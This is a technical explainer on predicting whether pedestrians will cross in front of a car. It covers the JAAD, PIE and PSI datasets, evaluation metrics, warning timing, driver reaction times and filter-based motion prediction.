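# Predicting pedestrian crossing intent from vehicle and roadside cameras for driver alerts

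## What a crossing prediction is and how a warning uses it

Pedestrian crossing prediction means estimating, from a short stretch of video or other sensor data, whether a person near the road will start to cross in front of a vehicle within the next second or two. Researchers have worked on it for more than a decade, mostly with cameras behind a car's windscreen and sometimes with cameras or laser scanners at the roadside. A self-driving car can use the estimate to plan its speed. In a car with a human driver, the estimate can trigger a warning meant to help the driver brake sooner.

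The US road-safety agency NHTSA projects in its *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) that 6,529 pedestrians died in US traffic crashes in 2025. That is about 18% of all US road deaths that year, and 8% fewer pedestrian deaths than in 2024.

### From camera to alert

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) describes an everyday scene filmed from a moving car. A woman walks towards the kerb, looking at her phone. As she gets close, she looks up and slows down because the car is still moving. The driver slows too, and she speeds up and crosses.

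A warning system in that car would go through five steps: detect, track, predict, decide and alert.

In the first step, detection, a neural network trained on labelled images finds the woman in every video frame, usually thirty a second, and draws a rectangle called a bounding box around her. Tracking then links her boxes from frame to frame into a history of one person. Her box shifts across the image partly because she walks and partly because the car moves, so many predictors also take in the car's speed. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Artificial Intelligence Empowered Solutions*, treat detection, tracking and two kinds of prediction (where a person will go and what the person means to do) as a single pipeline.

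The predictor takes the last half second or so of her track, often together with the image around her or the positions of her joints, and returns the estimated probability that she will start to cross. A decision rule compares that probability with a threshold. It can also use the car's distance and speed, and whether the driver is already braking. If the rule's conditions hold, the car alerts the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration.

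The right output changes several times in this scene. While the woman walks towards the road looking at her phone, a driver who has not noticed her needs an alert. Once she looks up and slows down, she will probably wait. When she speeds up again, she is certainly going to cross, but the driver has already slowed for her, so an alert would only be a nuisance.

Mistakes and delays early in the chain affect every later step. If a parked van hides a pedestrian from the detector, there is no track for the predictor to use. A predictor that needs sixteen frames cannot make its first prediction until about half a second after the detector first finds her.

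### Intention, action and risk

Research papers often mix up three questions about a pedestrian at the kerb: whether she wants to cross, whether she will start to cross in front of this car, and whether she will be in the car's path at a moment when that matters. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) calls these crossing intention, crossing action and event risk. Crossing action can be checked on video, but intention is a state of mind that nobody can observe directly.

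Papers in this field often use "intention" to mean the act of crossing. Rasouli and Kotseruba found "intention prediction" and "action prediction" almost equally common in the literature, and with few exceptions both terms meant predicting the action. A paper on "pedestrian intention" therefore probably forecasts crossings unless its labels show otherwise.

Pedestrians who want to cross often don't. In *PIE* (2019), Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues asked human viewers to judge the intentions of pedestrians filmed from a car. The viewers judged that 1,410 of them wanted to cross, but only 512 of those, a little over a third, went on to cross in front of the car. The rest did not, because of traffic or for some other reason. An alert for everyone judged to want to cross would therefore have been wrong nearly two times in three. Intention can still help a system decide whom to ignore. The viewers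 judged that 430 people did not want to cross, and a system could safely have ignored almost all of them.

A pedestrian can also cross in front of a car without being in danger from it. Rasouli and Kotseruba took 1,255 crossing samples from PIE's test videos, and the car was standing still in 792 of them (63%). Predicting these crossings correctly improves a predictor's score, but a driver waiting at a red light doesn't need a warning about them.

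To measure risk separately, Rasouli and Kotseruba divided the camera image into twelve vertical strips and had models predict which strip the pedestrian would be in three seconds later. They treated the strips nearest the centre as the most dangerous. This measure is rough because pedestrians six metres and sixty metres away can appear in the same strip.

They also trained one network, PedFormer, to estimate intention and action at the same time. It got both right on 63% of samples, only the action on 23%, and only the intention on 11%. So neither can be reliably inferred from the other. A driver alert depends on risk, and action is the closest substitute for it in most of the research.

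### How an ordinary collision warning differs

An ordinary pedestrian collision warning takes the current position, speed and direction of the car and the pedestrian, extends both paths in straight lines, and warns if they would meet too soon. It does not estimate what anyone is about to do. The time until the car and pedestrian would meet is called the time to collision. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same logic to define a "potential conflict" as a moment when a crash would follow if both kept their current speed and direction.

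The straight-line rule can warn too late. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, is two seconds away from a man standing at the kerb 28 metres ahead. Because he is standing still, the rule predicts that he will stay at the kerb, and the driver gets no warning. Half a second later he steps out at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second. The rule can now predict that he will be in the lane, but the car is only 21 metres and 1.5 seconds away, and the tracker needs a little more time to register that he has moved. A predictor that detected his turned head or shifting weight could have triggered the warning while he was still on the kerb.

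The rule also makes the opposite mistake when somebody walks briskly up to the kerb and stops, because a moment before stopping they are on course for the lane. Rasouli and colleagues give the example of a person at a bus stop who steps onto the road to see whether the bus is coming, which a method based on motion alone might take for a crossing. They argue that such methods work well when pedestrians are already crossing or just about to, and so react to an action in progress instead of anticipating it.

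Predicting a crossing allows an earlier warning than the straight-line rule does, but with less certainty, because the predictor responds to a crossing that may never happen rather than to something already happening. Each wrong prediction can become a false alarm.

### The datasets: JAAD, PIE and PSI

Most crossing predictors learn from, or face their tests on, three public collections of video filmed from cars.

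| | JAAD | PIE | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed | Mostly in Kremenchuk, Ukraine; some clips from Canada, the US and Germany | Downtown Toronto, by day, in dry weather | Everyday trips by 110 recruited drivers over one year |
| Footage | 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds | Over 6 hours | 196 clips of 15 seconds |
| Pedestrians | 2,786, of whom 686 have behaviour labels | 1,842 | 373 with intention labels |
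| Who judged intention | No vote | 15 viewers per clip | 9 to 24 licensed drivers per clip |

JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) is the oldest of these datasets. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017) describe its labels in *Are They Going to Cross?* Annotators drew boxes around the pedestrians and logged, with timestamps, what those close to the road did: whether they stood or walked, looked at the traffic for more than a second or only glanced, slowed down, sped up, nodded or made a hand gesture. The other pedestrians, called bystanders, have boxes but no behaviour labels. The pedestrians with behaviour labels were on average 6 to 20 metres from the car, compared with 20 to 45 metres for bystanders.

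York University's official page for the *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* lists 686 pedestrians with behaviour labels, of whom 495 cross and 191 do not. Researchers therefore report results on two versions of JAAD. JAADbeh contains only those 686 people, and JAADall adds the bystanders.

JAAD has an intention label, but it is nearly useless because it marks every bystander as not intending to cross and everyone else as intending to. Rasouli and Kotseruba, who helped create the dataset, chose not to use the label in their 2024 comparison.

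The same group at York University in Toronto created PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) in an attempt to measure intention properly. For each of the 1,842 pedestrians, the researchers cut a clip of about three seconds that ended before the moment of crossing. A red arrow marked the person, and viewers answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from definitely yes to definitely no. Five people watched every clip in a laboratory, and ten more per clip answered online, drawn from a pool of over 700 people in Canada and the United States. The intention label is the average of the answers. A sensor in the car also recorded its exact speed, which JAAD lacks.

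The averaged ratings look dependable. Ratings from the laboratory and online groups correlated at 0.90, and Rasouli and colleagues report agreement coefficients of 0.97 and 0.93 within the groups, where 1 is perfect. Those coefficients describe averaged ratings, which agree better than individual viewers do. It is more reassuring for safety that only two people crossed the street after viewers had judged that they did not want to. Still, the label records what viewers believed, since nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended.

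PSI (Pedestrian Situated Intent) samples from a different population of encounters. The underlying driving study logged 1.4 million miles and more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians, and annotators marked over 3,000 of these as potential conflicts in the sense given above. The 196 clips were drawn at random from those potential conflicts, so each one shows an encounter that mattered to the driver.

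Seventy-four people with US driving licences, aged 19 to 77, labelled the videos in the PSI dataset. They went through each video frame by frame, marked the pedestrian as "Cross", "Not Cross" or "Not Sure", and wrote down why whenever they changed their minds. PSI therefore records each driver's judgement over time, whereas PIE has one judgement per pedestrian. Average disagreement stayed below 20% in over 58% of the scenes, but in more than 30% there was a moment when fewer than half the drivers agreed on any one answer.

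PIE and PSI also define intention differently, so models trained on their labels learn different tasks. In PIE, intention means that the person wants to get to the other side at all, whether in front of this car or behind it. In PSI, it means that the person intends to cross this car's path, at this spot, before the car gets there. PSI's narrower definition is closer to what a driver alert needs, and the intention it describes can change from one second to the next.

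### The 2021 test protocol

Until 2021, researchers who used the same videos tested their models in incompatible ways. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos compared fourteen earlier models in *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* and found that the models' video input ranged from a single frame to ten seconds. About half of the models drew samples from a pedestrian's whole track, including the part where the person was already in the road. Those samples are easy to predict, so they raised the overall score.

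Their benchmark gives the predictor 16 frames of video, about half a second, ending 30 to 60 frames (one to two seconds) before the event. The event is the frame in which the pedestrian starts to cross or, for someone who never crosses, the last frame in which that person is visible. If a woman steps off the kerb ten seconds into a clip, the predictor receives half a second of video ending between seconds 8 and 9 and must predict whether she will cross. Kotseruba and colleagues chose the range of one to two seconds because a driver or an automated car needs some time for an emergency manoeuvre, and people are too unpredictable for longer forecasts to be practical.

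The protocol also specifies which videos are for training and which are for testing. For JAAD, it excludes clips shot at night, in bad weather or at low resolution, leaving 323 of the 346. The protocol counts backwards from an event whose time is already known, but a car on the road doesn't know that time in advance.

Researchers still generally follow the 2021 benchmark. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes JAAD and PIE as the most popular datasets for the task, and *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) uses the benchmark's JAAD split. Rasouli and Kotseruba, however, extended the time to event to three seconds in their 2024 tests. Two scores on the same dataset are comparable only if the tests also used the same timing.

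### Precision, recall and the base rate

Papers on crossing prediction report a few standard measures. The invented counts below describe a predictor that made predictions for 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of whom crossed in front of the car.

| | Did cross | Did not cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted "will cross" | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Predicted "will not cross" | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

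The base rate is the share of observed pedestrians who do cross in front of the car, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%.

Precision is the share of "will cross" predictions that are correct (80 of 170, or 47%). When it is low, drivers hear many alerts about people who stay on the pavement. Recall is the share of actual crossings that the system predicted (80 of 100, or 80%). When it is low, people step out without an alert.

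F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.59 here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so perfect recall cannot make up for very poor precision. F1 gives false alarms and missed crossings the same weight, which a warning designer may not want.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 89% in this example. A device that always answered "will not cross" would be 90% accurate but would never warn anyone.

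All these figures depend on the threshold above which the system counts a probability as "will cross". Lowering the threshold catches more crossings but adds more false alarms. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of non-crossers wrongly flagged (here 90 of 900, or 10%) at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An alert in a real car runs at one threshold at a time, so a good AUC does not guarantee an acceptable result at that threshold.

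The base rate affects some of these measures much more than others, and it differs greatly between the datasets. Counting by pedestrian, it is 72% in JAADbeh, 18% in JAADall and 28% in PIE. Always predicting "will cross" in JAADbeh would give a precision of 72%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.84.

On an ordinary drive the share is likely to be far lower, because most people on the pavement are walking along it. Suppose the invented predictor is used on a street where 10 people in 1,000 cross in front of the car, and it still catches 80% of crossers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It now flags 8 people who cross and 99 who do not, so its precision drops from 47% to about 7%, although its recall and AUC have not changed.

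## How early the driver must be warned

A driver alert helps only if it comes while the car still has room to stop. The car keeps its full speed while the system computes its answer and while the driver reacts, and only then does it start to slow. From the last camera frame behind the alert to standstill, it covers

distance = v × (system latency + driver reaction time) + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, a is its braking deceleration, and system latency is the delay between an event in the street and the alert about it. Dividing by v turns the distance into a time to collision:

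time needed = system latency + driver reaction time + v ÷ (2a)

The last term is half the braking time, because a car that slows evenly to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed. At 50 km/h, a hard stop on a dry road (7 m/s²) takes two seconds and 14 metres, which is the distance the car would cover in one second at full speed.

With a latency of 0.3 s and a reaction time of 1.5 s, a car at 50 km/h needs 0.3 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.8 s, or 39 metres. At 30 km/h it needs 2.4 s, or 20 metres. The lower speed roughly halves the distance but shortens the time by only 0.4 s, because latency and reaction take 1.8 s at either speed.

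A man standing at the kerb 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h is therefore already too close for the driver to stop in time. Even if the system alerted the driver immediately, the car would have about three metres left for braking once the driver reacted.

Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, reach similar figures using the braking that UN and US rules require of every new car. They calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 s to stop from 30 km/h and 3.4 s from 70 km/h, compared with 2.4 and 3.2 s from the formula above. The 2.8 s figure does not include the time brakes take to build up force. *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding* (2013) cites measurements of this delay of 0.1 to 0.35 s for a well-tuned system.

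*Reducing Unnecessary Alerts in Pedestrian Protection Systems Based on P2V Communications* (2024) simulated cars that receive pedestrians' positions by radio, and calculated how hard each driver would have to brake after an alert. With 700 pedestrians and a distance threshold of 40 metres, the hardest braking required was 6.03 m/s², which a modern car can manage.

### Subtracting the pedestrian's walk

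The pedestrian needs time as well, to get from the kerb to the strip of road that the car will pass over. Whatever time the walk takes, the system does not have to predict. In the least favourable timing, the car arrives just as the pedestrian enters its path, and the prediction must then come this long before the first step:

prediction needed = time needed − (distance from kerb to car's path ÷ walking speed)

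A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 2.1 s to cover 3 metres, roughly the width of a parking lane with some margin, and 0.4 s to cover half a metre.

| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to stop | 2.4 s | 2.8 s |
| Prediction needed, car's path 3 m from the kerb | 0.25 s | 0.65 s |
| Prediction needed, car's path 0.5 m from the kerb | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

These figures correspond to the benchmark's time to event, because both are measured from the last frame the predictor uses. The usual test range of one to two seconds is more than enough for a car passing 3 metres from the kerb, but too short for one passing close to it at 50 km/h. At that speed, a prediction two seconds ahead is early enough if the car's path is at least 1.1 metres from the pedestrian, and one second is enough if it is at least 2.5 metres away.

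A pedestrian who runs at 12 km/h covers the 3 metres in 0.9 s, so the prediction must come 1.9 s before the first step, instead of 0.65 s for someone walking. But the driver does not always have to stop, since slowing down may give the pedestrian time to clear the lane.

In most of these cases, a system that waits for the pedestrian's first movement warns the driver too late. *Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* (Quintero, Parra and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that recognised a person starting to walk 125 milliseconds after the knee first moved, with 80% accuracy on clean motion-capture recordings. At 50 km/h, with the car's path 3 metres from the kerb, an alert triggered at that moment would come almost 0.8 s too late for the driver to stop.

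Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they are made. Of 40 papers that Vinkestijn and You surveyed, only 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and seven tested up to four seconds. Their own system adds a vision-language model, a network that interprets images together with text, to a predictor based on motion. On the PIE dataset, it reached an F1 of 0.78 at one second before the event, 0.74 at two, 0.73 at three and 0.66 at four. These scores are somewhat inflated because Vinkestijn and You chose each alert threshold on one half of the test set and scored the system on the other half.

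Predictions made three seconds ahead are only slightly worse than those made two seconds ahead, which is encouraging for the pedestrian half a metre from the car's path. But a predictor can learn little from movement that early, so it has to rely mostly on other cues. In PIE, 38% of the people who later crossed were moving towards the road four seconds beforehand, against 30% of those who did not cross, and the gap widened only in the last two seconds.

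### How fast drivers react

Reaction time is the largest term in the formula and varies the most between people. Crash investigators conventionally use 1.5 s. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, gives this as the normal response time to a pedestrian entering the lane.

*Driver Response Time to Midblock Crossing Pedestrians* (Toxopeus, Attalla and colleagues, 2018) measured drivers' response times in a simulator. Fifty volunteers drove at about 60 km/h along a copy of a road in Mississauga, Ontario. A pedestrian who had been standing and talking on the far pavement turned and ran across the road, 4.35 s before the car would have hit him. Response time is the time from when his foot touched the road to when the driver touched the brake or turned the wheel.

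The drivers took 1.46 s on average to respond, close to the conventional figure, but their times varied widely. The fastest 15% responded within 0.82 s, and the slowest 15% took longer than 2.01 s. Four drivers hit the pedestrian, three of them after taking more than three seconds to respond. The volunteers were about 23 years old on average and drove in simulated daylight, so the results may not hold for older drivers or at night.

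Reaction time also depends on the situation. Marradi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florence used a simulator with eye tracking to study drivers who met a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. In one scenario the speed limit was 50 km/h and the pedestrian appeared far enough away for a car at that speed to stop, and in the other the limit was 30 km/h and the pedestrian appeared correspondingly closer. Reactions were slower and more variable at the 50 km/h limit. Speed and distance changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it suggests that a fixed 1.5 s is least safe on the faster road, where the driver already needs the most time.

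None of these drivers received a warning, and they spent part of their reaction time noticing the pedestrian, which an alert might shorten. In *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior*, Banerjee, Jeihani and colleagues (2021) tested 93 people in a simulated downtown Baltimore, where a jaywalker appeared about 40 metres ahead. Drivers took an average of 0.29 s to release the accelerator with a warning and 0.36 s without one. In both cases, they took another 0.2 s to apply the brake.

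This experiment does not justify using 0.49 s in the formula. Banerjee and colleagues left out 83 of the 186 runs because the driver failed to yield or missed the pedestrian through speeding, so the averages describe only the drivers who coped. Every participant also drove without the warning first, and may have been half expecting a pedestrian by the time the warning came. The gain from the warning was 0.07 s, which is small compared with the difference between a fast and a slow driver.

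The same experiment casts doubt on the braking term, which assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s². The drivers' strongest deceleration averaged only 2.6 m/s² with the warning and 2.3 m/s² without it. They mostly needed to let the pedestrian pass, which takes less braking than an emergency stop. Still, if a driver had to stop completely from 50 km/h and braked at 2.6 m/s², the time needed would rise from 2.8 to about 4.5 s.

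A warning in the driver's line of sight can also help. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Include pedestrian collision warnings on in-vehicle heads-up displays to reduce reaction time* (2018) summarises a study in which sixteen drivers met real pedestrians in a car park. The drivers reacted faster when a display projected the word "BRAKE" and a virtual shadow into their view of the road.

Alerts are mainly for distracted drivers. NHTSA tested 64 of them on a different hazard, a stationary vehicle, and issued the alert 2.1 s before the collision. A driver who took the conventional 1.5 s to react would have had 0.6 s left, just enough to stop from 30 km/h when braking at 7 m/s², but not from 50 km/h.

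Earlier warnings do not always produce smoother driving. *Investigating Driver Decision-Making in Pedestrian Crossing Scenarios* reports a simulator study in which thirty drivers received pedestrian warnings with different lead times, the shortest being three seconds. Drivers changed speed most unevenly with three seconds' warning in light traffic, as one would expect from people hurrying to respond, but with five seconds' warning in dense traffic. All the lead times tested were longer than the 2.5 s between alert and collision in the 50 km/h example.

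### Where the system's delay comes from

The 0.3 s allowed for the system is an assumed total for several delays. The first is the wait between a movement and the next camera image, which lasts up to 0.033 s at thirty frames a second.

The software must then find the pedestrian, update the track and compute a probability. Kim, Ka and colleagues (2020), in *A Real-Time Predictive Pedestrian Collision Warning Service for Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems*, built a warning system around a camera at an intersection. It produced 35.76 intention predictions a second, or one every 0.028 s. This rate measures throughput, so if several stages run in parallel, each image can take longer than 0.028 s to process. Computing times differ greatly between networks.

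Filling a 16-frame observation window takes 0.53 s, longer than either of these steps, but it happens only once for each pedestrian because every new frame then replaces the oldest one. The window fills long before a warning is needed if the pedestrian has been walking along the pavement in full view, but if they step out from behind a van, the delay raises the time needed at 50 km/h from 2.8 to 3.3 s, in which the car travels 46 metres.

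Wolf (2021), in *Early warning of pedestrians and cyclists*, describes a system in a Volkswagen test car that fitted a straight line to each pedestrian's positions, which the camera supplied 36 times a second. The system needed at least 12 samples (0.33 s) to estimate movement across the road and 30 (0.83 s) to estimate movement along it. Even 30 samples were usually too few for movement along the road, and waiting for more made the warning too late to be useful. On test drives in towns, the camera typically followed a pedestrian over only two or three metres of walking.

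A roadside camera system must send its result to the car by radio, which adds a delay. Kim and colleagues left this delay out of their work and assumed it would be acceptable.

The alert itself takes time to reach the driver. Wolf's test car gave spoken warnings, such as "Watch out for the pedestrian on the left", which had to wait if the navigation system was already talking. Wolf concluded that a sound like an ordinary pedestrian collision warning, but less urgent, would be better.

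| Source of delay | Size | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next camera frame | Up to 0.033 s at 30 frames a second | Kim and colleagues |
| Filling the observation window, once per pedestrian | 0.53 s for 16 frames | Vinkestijn and You |
| Filling it in the Volkswagen test car | 0.33 s across the road, 0.83 s along it | Wolf |
| Computing an intention prediction | 0.028 s between results | Kim and colleagues |
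| Radio link from the roadside | Left out | Kim and colleagues |
| Spoken warning | Length of the prompt, plus any prompt already playing | Wolf |

An in-car system that warns with a simple sound can plausibly stay within 0.3 s once it has tracked a pedestrian for half a second. A spoken warning probably takes longer, because the driver has to hear most of the sentence to understand it.

The camera limits what the system can detect, however fast the computer is. Wolf cites an estimate that a head must be at least 25 pixels wide in the image for a system to recognise which way it is turned. At 40 metres, that requires a 12-megapixel camera with a 40-degree field of view. At 50 km/h, the alert must be under way at almost exactly this distance.

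### What a tenth of a second is worth

Suppose an alert comes just in time for the car to stop at the pedestrian's feet. If it comes slightly later, the car needs v × delay more road than it has, and it passes the pedestrian at the speed from which it would have stopped in that extra distance:

impact speed = √(2 × a × v × delay)

| Delay | Impact speed from 30 km/h | Impact speed from 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
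| 0.1 s | 12 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 17 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 21 km/h | 27 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 27 km/h | 35 km/h |

The first tenth of a second of delay raises the impact speed most because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. By comparison, a car that would have hit the pedestrian at 40 km/h hits at 43 km/h if the alert comes a tenth of a second later. In the experiment by Toxopeus and colleagues, the slowest 15% of drivers were about half a second slower than the average driver. A system timed for the average driver can therefore leave a slower one hitting the pedestrian at 35 km/h or more.

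The effect of this on injuries depends on speed. According to World Health Organization figures cited by Quintero and colleagues, an adult pedestrian has a less than 20% chance of dying when struck at below 50 km/h and an almost 60% chance at 80 km/h.

Kim and colleagues repeat a claim that emergency braking 0.16 s earlier could cut the severity of injuries to 50%. They did not measure this but cite two earlier works, one of which they describe as a predictor of crossing intention based on pedestrians' age, gender and movement, not as a study of injuries. They also don't give the car's speed or its distance from the pedestrian when braking began, both of which affect how much earlier braking reduces injuries.

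A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 2.2 metres in 0.16 s. With braking at 7 m/s², starting 0.16 s earlier lets a car that would have struck the pedestrian at 20 km/h stop just in time, but only reduces a 40 km/h impact to 35 km/h. No single percentage can describe the benefit of braking earlier, so a designer should calculate it for the speeds and distances the system will face.

### Why automatic braking can wait longer

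Automatic emergency braking removes the driver's reaction time from the formula. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) gives about 0.17 s for such a system to sense the need to brake and 0.2 s for the braking to take effect. The review gives a total of 0.7 s for a human driver, which is well below the 1.5 s used above and probably suits a driver who is already paying attention.

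If an automatic system takes 0.37 s to respond, instead of the 1.8 s allowed for system and driver, a car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 s at that speed. If the car's path lies 3 metres from the kerb, the system can wait until the pedestrian has been walking for almost 0.8 s and still stop the car in time. By then the pedestrian is more than a metre into the road, so the system can respond to observed movement. If the path lies half a metre from the kerb, the system must act about one second before the pedestrian steps out. Without a prediction, even an automatic system can then only reduce the speed of the collision.

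Without assistance, drivers brake only briefly before hitting a pedestrian. Yanagisawa describes a study of 243 pedestrian crashes in Germany between 1999 and 2003, in which the drivers had braked for 0.67 s on average. A simulated automatic system, limited to 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²), braked for 1.4 s.

Braking early had a similar effect in simulations of hidden crossings. In *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a radio message about a road user out of sight triggered gentle automatic braking at 4 m/s², followed by full emergency braking. Starting the gentle stage 1.5 s before the collision avoided every crash in the scenarios with a bicycle, but some scenarios with another car needed 2.0 s. An alert at 1.5 s would have left a driver with a 1.5 s reaction time no time to brake.

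An automatic braking system that waits must then brake hard, and a wrong decision causes an unexpected emergency stop. A mistaken alert causes an unnecessary sound, so alerts can be given earlier and on weaker evidence, within the limits of what drivers will tolerate. *Integrated Pedestrian Safety Assessment* (Lübbe, 2015) compared warnings with automatic braking, using a model of driver reactions drawn from a volunteer study. Some of the modelled warnings were less effective than automatic braking, but one that activated early and included a short brake pulse reduced the cost of deaths and injuries by as much.

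## Predicting from motion and trajectory

The simplest crossing predictors use only the pedestrian's past positions, which come from a tracker. They extend these positions into a future path and predict a crossing if that path enters the road in front of the car. Positions take little computation, and a camera can still measure them at distances where a face is only a few pixels wide. But a track changes only after the pedestrian has changed pace or direction, and by then it may be too late to warn the driver.

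### From pixels to metres

A camera measures directions, not distances, so the system first has to work out how far away the pedestrian is. If the distance is Z metres and the pedestrian appears u pixels to the side of the image centre, the sideways offset in metres is

X = Z × u ÷ f

Here f is the focal length in pixels, which is 1,200 in the examples below.

A system with a single camera can estimate a pedestrian's distance from the height of the bounding box by assuming the person's height. If a 1.5-metre-tall child standing 20 metres away fills 90 pixels, a system that assumes a height of 1.7 metres places the child almost 23 metres away. Rasouli, Rohani and Luo (2020), in *Bifold and Semantic Reasoning for Pedestrian Behavior Prediction*, describe a related problem in which two people of different heights walking side by side can leave the same kind of image track as two equally tall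 people who are far apart.

Two cameras mounted side by side avoid the need to guess height. The pedestrian appears at slightly different places in the two images, and the distance is f × B ÷ d, where B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. *Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction* (Kooij, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) used cameras 22 cm apart. With that gap, a pedestrian 20 metres away shifts by 13 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 1.5 metres. At 40 metres, the same error changes it by more than 6 metres. A laser scanner measures distance directly.

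The system must then remove the car's own motion. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 6.9 metres in half a second. Suppose a woman is 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right of the camera's axis. If she stands still, she appears 180 pixels from the image centre at the start of that half second and 276 pixels from it at the end. If she walks towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s, she ends up 211 pixels from the centre, so she still moves outwards in the image.

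Wheel sensors measure how far the car has travelled and a gyroscope measures how far it has turned. With both, the system can convert each measurement into a fixed position on the ground:

ground position = car's position + (pedestrian's position relative to the car, rotated by the car's heading)

Small errors in the heading have large effects. If the gyroscope is wrong by one degree per second, a person standing 20 metres ahead seems to drift sideways at 0.35 m/s, a quarter of walking pace. Kooij and colleagues tested whether such errors mattered in their recordings by replacing the measured positions of the pedestrian and kerb with hand-labelled ones. The forecasts hardly changed, so good stereo cameras can be accurate enough, at least for pedestrians in clear view.

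Many neural networks forecast where the bounding box will be in the image, without converting to metres, and take the car's speed as an extra input. Rasouli, Rohani and Luo feed in two corners of the box instead of its centre, because the corners also show how fast the box is growing and hence how fast the car is approaching. Knittel, Antonello and colleagues object in *Comparison of Pedestrian Prediction Models from Trajectory and Appearance Data* (2023) that it is unclear how well such forecasts translate into positions on the road. A warning system needs those positions to work out whether the car and the pedestrian will meet.

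### Constant speed and the Kalman filter

The simplest forecast assumes that the pedestrian will keep the same speed and direction. It needs a good estimate of current speed, and raw positions give a very poor one. If each measured position is off by about 10 cm, the speed calculated from two consecutive frames at 30 frames per second is off by about 4 m/s, three times walking pace.

A Kalman filter gets a usable speed by combining many measurements. It keeps a running estimate of the pedestrian's position and speed, together with the uncertainty of each, and repeats two steps for every frame. In the prediction step, it moves the position forward by speed × time and increases the uncertainty a little. In the update step, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

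new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The factor K, called the gain, depends on how reliable the prediction is relative to the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts that a man is 2.00 metres from the kerb, with an uncertainty of 5 cm, and the camera measures 2.10 metres, with an uncertainty of 10 cm. The gain is 5² ÷ (5² + 10²) = 0.2, so the new estimate is 2.02 metres. The filter adjusts its speed estimate in the same way. To forecast one second ahead, it repeats the prediction step without any updates, and the uncertainty grows each time.

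Designers choose how much change in speed the filter allows for. If they allow for little, the estimate is smooth but lags when the pedestrian slows down. Allowing for more reduces the lag, but the filter then also treats measurement noise as slowing down.

Knittel and colleagues tested a filter that also estimates acceleration and assumes it fades out over a fraction of a second. It did worse than assuming constant speed, with an error three seconds ahead of 0.98 metres, against 0.84. Acceleration is even harder to measure from noisy positions than speed is, and a wrong acceleration spoils the whole forecast.

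### Switching between walking and standing

A pedestrian near a kerb usually does one of two things, walk or stand, and a single constant-speed model describes only steady movement. A switching filter contains a model for each:

- walking: next position = position + the person's own walking speed × time
- standing: next position = position

With every new frame, the filter compares the measurement with each model's prediction and raises the probability of the model that came closer. It also uses transition probabilities, including the chance that a walking person stops between one frame and the next. Its forecast is the average of the two models' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. *Pedestrian Path Prediction with Recursive Bayesian Filters* (Schneider and Gavrila, 2013) compared single filters with combinations of constant-speed, constant-acceleration and turning models on pedestrians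 who crossed, stopped, started walking or turned into the road.

### A walker at the kerb

Suppose two men are each 1.5 metres from the kerb, walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. One keeps going and reaches the kerb in 1.1 s. The other slows down at 1 m/s², covers 1.4² ÷ 2 = 0.98 metres, and stops after 1.4 s, about half a metre short of the kerb.

The two men's positions differ by ½ × 1 m/s² × t², which is only 0.5 cm after 0.1 s, 4.5 cm after 0.3 s and 12.5 cm after 0.5 s. The constant-speed forecast for the braking man is almost as alarming as the one for the other man. For the first 0.8 s after he starts to brake, it keeps predicting that he will reach the kerb in 1.0 to 1.2 s, because his speed and remaining distance shrink together.

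The table gives the number of frames needed to tell the men apart at thirty frames a second, assuming each position has an error of about 10 cm and the system may be wrong 5% of the time in either direction.

| Method | Frames after braking starts | Time left before the other man reaches the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the newest position with a constant-speed forecast | 25 (0.83 s) | 0.24 s |
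| Filter that switches between walking and standing | 21 (0.70 s) at the earliest | 0.37 s at most |
| Best possible use of positions alone | 18 (0.60 s) | 0.47 s |

The switching filter cannot switch from walking to standing before frame 21, because until then the braking man is moving faster than 0.7 m/s, which is closer to walking than to standing. Noise delays the switch further. The last row assumes a system that is given the man's exact speed before braking and his exact braking rate. No predictor that uses only positions, whether hand-written or learned, can beat that system.

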